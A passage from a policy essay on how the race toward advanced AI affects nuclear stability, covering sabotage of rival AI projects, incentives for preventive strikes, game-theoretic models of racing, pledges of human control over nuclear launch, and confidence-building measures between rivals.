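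Attacking a rival's AI could also lead to nuclear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes tactical nuclear strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks these are much less likely than cyberattacks.

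Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work, giving a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM could fail dangerously about two-thirds as often as it succeeds.

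Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would make them easier to manage. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even without MAIM, but this doesn't show that sabotage would stay limited.

The effect of sabotage on nuclear risk depends mostly on the method. States regularly hack each other, so a covert cyberattack that set a project back a year might cause little alarm, and an insecure state could use that year to dig tunnels and disperse its launchers. The risk would be much greater if the targeted data centre also served the rival's armed forces, because the rival might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. Physical attacks would raise the risk most. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM would become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working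 and only missile threats were left.

### Why a closing window makes war tempting

Strategists distinguish pre-emption, striking because an attack seems imminent, from preventive war, fighting now because the balance of power will be worse later. A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its missiles in three years might see those years as its last chance to fight on tolerable terms.

The rival could try to remove this motive by promising never to exploit its advantage, but nobody could enforce the promise once the rival was dominant. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the country would restrict itself that much.

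An invented example shows when an attack might look better than waiting. Suppose that if the state waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will use AI to disarm and dominate it, which counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is then 200. A strike on the rival's data centres would bring conventional retaliation, a loss of 50, and a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, also a loss of 1,000. The strike's expected loss is therefore 150, so it looks better than waiting if it is certain to end the danger. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the remaining danger raises the expected loss to about 250, and waiting is better. The strike needs at least a 75 per cent chance of ending the danger. If the chance of nuclear war is 20 per cent instead of 10, the expected loss is 250 even when the strike is certain to work, so waiting is better.

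Leaders have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Neither attack happened, though China had few or no nuclear weapons to strike back with. Israel and the United States did attack Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that governments are far more willing to attack a state that can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

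Data centres are nonetheless becoming military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the American think tank CNAS, urges Washington to rehearse how and when it might act to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It raises the possibility of striking Chinese data centres, and the risk that this would lead to a general war. The stronger state may therefore also be tempted to attack, and an insecure state could provoke the attack it fears by trying to catch up in AI.

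The risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race will make war more likely, and the newsletter Import AI sums up their answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This makes it risky to warn governments, because a leader who becomes convinced that AI could upset the balance of power has more reason to negotiate limits but also more reason to attack.

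The belief that the first state to build AGI will dominate its rivals could easily be wrong. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into military and economic power. The research institute LawAI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. In that case, a state that started a preventive war would risk nuclear retaliation to stop a rival from gaining dominance it would not have gained anyway.

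### When the fear of disaster stops restraining anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to argue that the prospect of catastrophe won't slow an AI race, although it does restrain nuclear-armed states. Two states are close to deploying AGI. V is what it is worth to the winner, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is what each side loses if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

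Deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe harms both states no matter which one causes it, so its term appears in both lines and cancels out. A state therefore does better to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

In Tan's nuclear case, V is the gain from disarming the rival and π is the chance that a first strike succeeds. A state that waits survives and has a payoff of zero, so D no longer cancels out. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the larger the gain a leader would need to justify starting one.

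That assumes a secure second strike, which an insecure state doubts it has. To extend the model to such a state, let r be the chance that the rival attacks if the state waits, and suppose that this attack would also cause a loss of D. The gain needed to justify striking first is then [I + (1 − π − r)D]/π. The table uses π = 0.5 and I = 10.

| Situation | Gain needed if D is 1,000 | Gain needed if D is 2,000 |
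|---|---|---|
| AI race | 20 | 20 |
| Nuclear standoff, waiting is safe | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| Nuclear standoff, 30% chance of attack if the state waits | 420 | 820 |
| Nuclear standoff, 50% chance of attack if the state waits | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the disaster is as likely if the state waits as if it attacks, so the size of the disaster no longer deters the state from attacking. A state that no longer believes it can deter an attack can end up in the position Tan describes for the AI race.

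Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that if a state doesn't deploy first, its rival will. If neither state deploys, neither suffers the catastrophe, and both would prefer that outcome throughout the suicide region. Tan justifies the assumption by starting the model when the race is already under way. Models that allow restraint can give the opposite answer. Tan cites one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

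The winner-takes-all assumption also matters, because if the second state got half the benefits of safe AGI, neither would have any reason to hurry. Tan also assumes that AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, a larger D makes it race harder, because it believes the world is safer if it deploys first.

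The table also overstates the chances of a weak nuclear state, which could hardly expect a 50 per cent chance of disarming a strong one. With a 5 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of being attacked if it waits, it would need to gain 9,200 to justify striking first, more than nine times what it would lose in the catastrophe. An all-out first strike would therefore be a terrible choice for most insecure states, even very frightened ones. The stronger rival has a better chance of success and so has more reason to strike first, especially if it expects the weaker state to panic. The weaker state can reduce that chance by hiding its forces better, whereas a preventive attack would give the rival a reason to try to disarm it. The weaker state is more likely to attempt a limited attack than an all-out one, for example on data centres or satellites, believing that the rival will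 limit its response too.

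## What would make the dangerous choices less attractive?

A state that is confident its missiles are well hidden has less reason to put them on alert, automate their launch or attack a rival's data centres. Diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has done little to build that confidence. Governments have mainly asked one another to promise that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Such a promise rules out automated launch but does not reduce the fear that makes it attractive, and a frightened government may break the promise in the kind of crisis where it matters. The main test of any measure is therefore whether it would make a state less insecure.

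### Who has promised human control

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that people would keep control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Su and colleagues recount. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower commitment, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The word "informing" in the 2022 declaration could cover the software that assesses a missile warning. Under the 2024 wording, a president could approve whatever that software recommended and still comply.

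The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, goes further than either. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines stating that AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state voted for it.

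The table shows what each nuclear-armed state has said and whether it opposed the resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier.

| State | Public position on human control | Voted against in committee |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pledges of 2022 and 2024 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Pledge of 2022 | Yes |
| France | Pledge of 2022 | Yes |
| China | Pledge of 2024 | No |
| India | Said in February 2026 that humans would make the decision | No |
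| Pakistan | Endorsed a general set of principles on military AI | No |
| Russia | No formal pledge | Yes |
| Israel | None | Yes |
| North Korea | None | Yes |

India made its statement after Su and colleagues' October 2025 survey, which listed it among the states with no clear official position. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, reads the statement as showing that India accepts the resolution's basic principle that human judgement must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. The closest Russia has come to such a statement is a December 2024 remark by the commander of its land-based missile forces, who called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. That reasoning leaves Russia free to change its position as AI improves.

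France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the text even though it cites their own earlier promises. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States said could lead to "a global governance regime". *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the American delegation also called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

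The three governments may have had other reasons to object to the nuclear resolution. It covers far more than the launch decision, asks them to explain how they put human control into practice, and begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. It is also harder for a government to reinterpret a sentence that 118 countries adopted than one it wrote itself.

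The talks continued in 2026, but the states that matter most took little part. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members met in Geneva in June for the first exchange on military AI under UN auspices. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

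Kimball (2026) complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states have held no sustained discussions on how each would carry out or enforce the principle of human control. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, had hoped President Donald Trump and Xi would open talks on AI and nuclear risk at a summit planned for September.

### What "human control" leaves open

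Officials use "human control" to mean at least two things. A human "in the loop" has to approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. Someone with two minutes to stop an automated launch is on the loop, and a government could call that human control.

The bigger gap is in what happens before the decision. In March 2026, US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This doesn't contradict the American pledges, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what control means if leaders depend on AI for their picture of a crisis, or if AI has left so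 little time to decide that they need it to keep up.

Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials have privately worried that it makes a *human* decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the principle from a declaration on military AI that it was seeking support for in 2023.

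Even a precise pledge would be nearly impossible to verify. Arms inspectors normally rely on physical measurements. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts therefore developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that every expert would accept.

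Inspectors who watched an officer turn a key at a command post could not tell whether the software was able to launch weapons without it, and an engineer could change the software an hour after they left. To be sure, they would have to examine the code and wiring of the entire network. A rival planning a decapitation strike would want the same information, so an honest state would refuse the inspection as firmly as a dishonest one.

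A promise not to automate launch can be useful even if rivals can't verify it. Most leaders already have good reasons not to automate launch, and a public pledge gives officials who agree something to cite. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system. A pledge may also slightly reassure a rival that worries about a computer error.

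But it does nothing about an insecure state's main fear, losing its weapons in a first strike, because a person can order that strike as easily as a machine can.

### Safeguards a state can adopt alone

A state can make its own forces less likely to fire by mistake without its rival's agreement. It could start with a fail-safe review, in which independent experts regularly examine its nuclear systems for anything that might cause accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI, because AI undermines assumptions that reviewers could make before, such as that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave as designed.

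A review can also make a state feel safer. If reviewers find that one relay station carries the orders for a third of the launchers, the state can build a second station, and its leaders will have less reason to fear losing contact with those launchers. But a poor state may learn of more flaws than it can afford to fix, and an autocrat's engineers may not dare to report the flaws they find.

Requiring two independent warning systems to agree before anyone considers a launch is a strong protection against false alarms, but it also makes a state more likely to miss a real attack. How much more likely depends on the kind of attack. If each system detects 99 per cent of large missile attacks and they miss attacks independently, requiring both to agree raises the share of missed attacks only from 1 to about 2 per cent. But if each detects only 60 per cent of raids by stealthy cruise missiles,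 the share missed rises from 40 to 64 per cent. A state that feared such a raid would be tempted to act on one system alone.

Separating the people who judge a warning from those who can authorise a launch has a similar drawback, because the two groups need time to talk. A president with seven minutes to decide can probably spare one minute for this, but leaders in a war between India and Pakistan could not.

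Kimball also recommends that states stop planning to retaliate within minutes. The United States would lose little by waiting, since its submarines could still retaliate later. But in the earlier example, waiting cuts the insecure state's retaliation from about 42 warheads to 13 unless it has dispersed its launchers. It would therefore be sensible for such a state to disperse and hide its launchers before slowing its procedures, and it is unlikely to be persuaded to slow down until its missiles are safe.

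States could also build technical limits into their command networks. Kimball suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might stop targeting software from ordering a drone to strike near a nuclear base until a senior officer had approved it. A firebreak would protect the rival more than the state that installed it, so states would have more reason to adopt them together than alone.

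### Reassurance between rivals

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting the number or type of weapons. Fujimoto and Benz consider them more realistic for now than a treaty limiting military AI. Private companies lead AI development, much of it happens on ordinary computers, and the technology may have changed before diplomats finish negotiating.

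Su and colleagues suggest borrowing from two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that regulated behaviour. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, among other provisions, barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's vessels. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered accidental border crossings, the hazardous use of lasers and harmful interference with command-and-control networks.

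A version for autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between underwater drones and missile submarines, or require a surveillance drone to identify itself by an agreed signal. It would also need to hold each state responsible for what its vehicles do, whatever the cause. The old agreements could leave this rule out because two captains who come too close can talk by radio. An uncrewed vessel can only follow its programmed instructions, and its owner can always blame a malfunction.

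Such rules are easier to check than a pledge of human control, because a navy can tell that a drone came within a kilometre of a submarine base without seeing the drone's software.

Advance notice can prevent some misunderstandings too, but only if it reaches the right people. Norway had announced the research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews. States could give notice of large drone exercises or missile tests without revealing anything about their algorithms. An insecure state would still be as vulnerable as before, but it would have fewer occasions to think an attack had begun.

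Limits on threatening a rival's nuclear forces would do more to reduce its insecurity. Su and colleagues propose steps to ensure that states never arm drones with nuclear weapons or use drones against nuclear infrastructure. Ukraine's AI-guided drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. An agreement between Moscow and Washington would not bind Ukraine, so it would have to cover the help each gives its allies and partners.

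A promise not to hack or bomb a rival's NC3 would work only if each side revealed which sites to avoid, and neither wants to give the other a target list. A state can partly solve this on its own by moving its nuclear communications onto separate networks and away from conventional command posts, so that nobody could attack them by accident. But separate networks are expensive, and some governments may like the protection that a mixed network gives their conventional forces.

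Rivals could agree not to follow each other's missile submarines in set areas near their home ports. Each state could patrol its own area and would have some chance of noticing a violation. China would gain a good deal, because its submarines are noisy and therefore easier to follow. The United States would give up something it values, since the same waters could shelter the submarines and warships China would use in a war over Taiwan.

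### Should a state help its rival keep a secure second strike?

The one large precedent for this kind of restraint is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It limited their missile defences so severely that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons intended to get past American defences.

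The argument for restraint is that a rival with a secure second strike can afford to wait.

The main objection to restraint is that it gives up a military advantage. The United States has long wanted to be able to limit the damage to itself in a nuclear war, and this ability may make its promise to protect its allies more believable to them. A more secure rival might also feel freer to start a conventional war. Su and colleagues think states' desire for strategic advantage makes blanket bans on AI capabilities unlikely.

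In the example of 100 launchers, suppose the rival can now destroy so many in a first strike that only 13 warheads would hit it in retaliation. If the rival exercised restraint, such as by giving up some of its means of tracking launchers, 42 would hit it. If the rival starts every war, restraint reduces the expected number of warheads hitting it only if restraint cuts the chance of war by more than two thirds.

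But the exposed state may fire first because it is afraid, and then 70 warheads arrive in either case. If half of all wars begin that way, the average is about 42 warheads without restraint and 56 with it:

(13 + 70) / 2 ≈ 42 and (42 + 70) / 2 = 56

Restraint would then be the better choice if it cut the chance of war by about a quarter. The ability to disarm an enemy is therefore most valuable to a country that is sure it will strike first, and less valuable if it frightens the enemy into firing.

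Nobody knows how much restraint would reduce the chance of war. A reduction of a quarter seems achievable if fear is the main danger, as in a crisis over a false alarm, but much less likely if the rival is set on conquest and uses its nuclear weapons to deter others from stopping it. So the case for restraint is stronger against a cautious state with a small arsenal than against an aggressive one, and governments tend to disagree about which kind they are facing.

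What a state can credibly give up is also limited. The software that recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image can recognise a tank or a fishing boat too, so no armed force will stop using it, and a rival couldn't check whether it had. Restraint is most believable where others can see it, as with the number of interceptors a country builds or where it sends its drones and submarines, but few advances in AI are that visible.

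An insecure state is safer protecting itself than relying on its rival's restraint. The rival can still help by not treating every new tunnel or decoy as preparation for an attack, which is a smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

### The states with the least reason to sign

If Horowitz is right that insecure states are the most likely to automate their nuclear forces, the states that would most readily sign an agreement against automation are those that never wanted it. A state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war would be giving up something it might need in return for a promise about its rival's launch procedures, which are not what it fears.

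The record of pledges fits this only partly. Russia and North Korea, two of the states that researchers consider most open to automation, have made none. But China made one with the United States in 2024, even though it has good reason to doubt that its forces would survive an American attack, and India has made its position clearer. Perhaps China and India expect dispersal, silos and better warning to solve the problem without automation. Israel, like Russia and North Korea, has made no pledge, but probably mainly because it refuses to confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

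A better bargain would give the insecure state something it needs. The stronger side could limit its interceptors or keep its drones away from command bunkers, and the weaker side could store its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. Each side could see, at least partly, whether the other was keeping its promise. Both could also pledge human control over launch without giving up much, although neither could verify the other's pledge.

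If a state wins concessions in such a bargain by hinting that it might let a machine launch its missiles, other states may do the same. The stronger side could make this less tempting by offering the same terms to rivals that have made no such threats.

North Korea would be the hardest case. If South Korea's government renounced its plans to kill the North's leaders, it would face strong opposition at home, and Pyongyang probably wouldn't believe it. Technical help might be easier to arrange. Nuclear-armed states have cooperated before on locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, according to Su and colleagues. China might be able to offer North Korea such locks, along with more durable communications, without arousing the suspicion that American equipment would. If Kim's officers could still receive orders after an attack on the capital, he would have less use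 for a machine that launches weapons when orders can't get through. Seoul and Washington might object because this help would also make North Korea's nuclear force more reliable.
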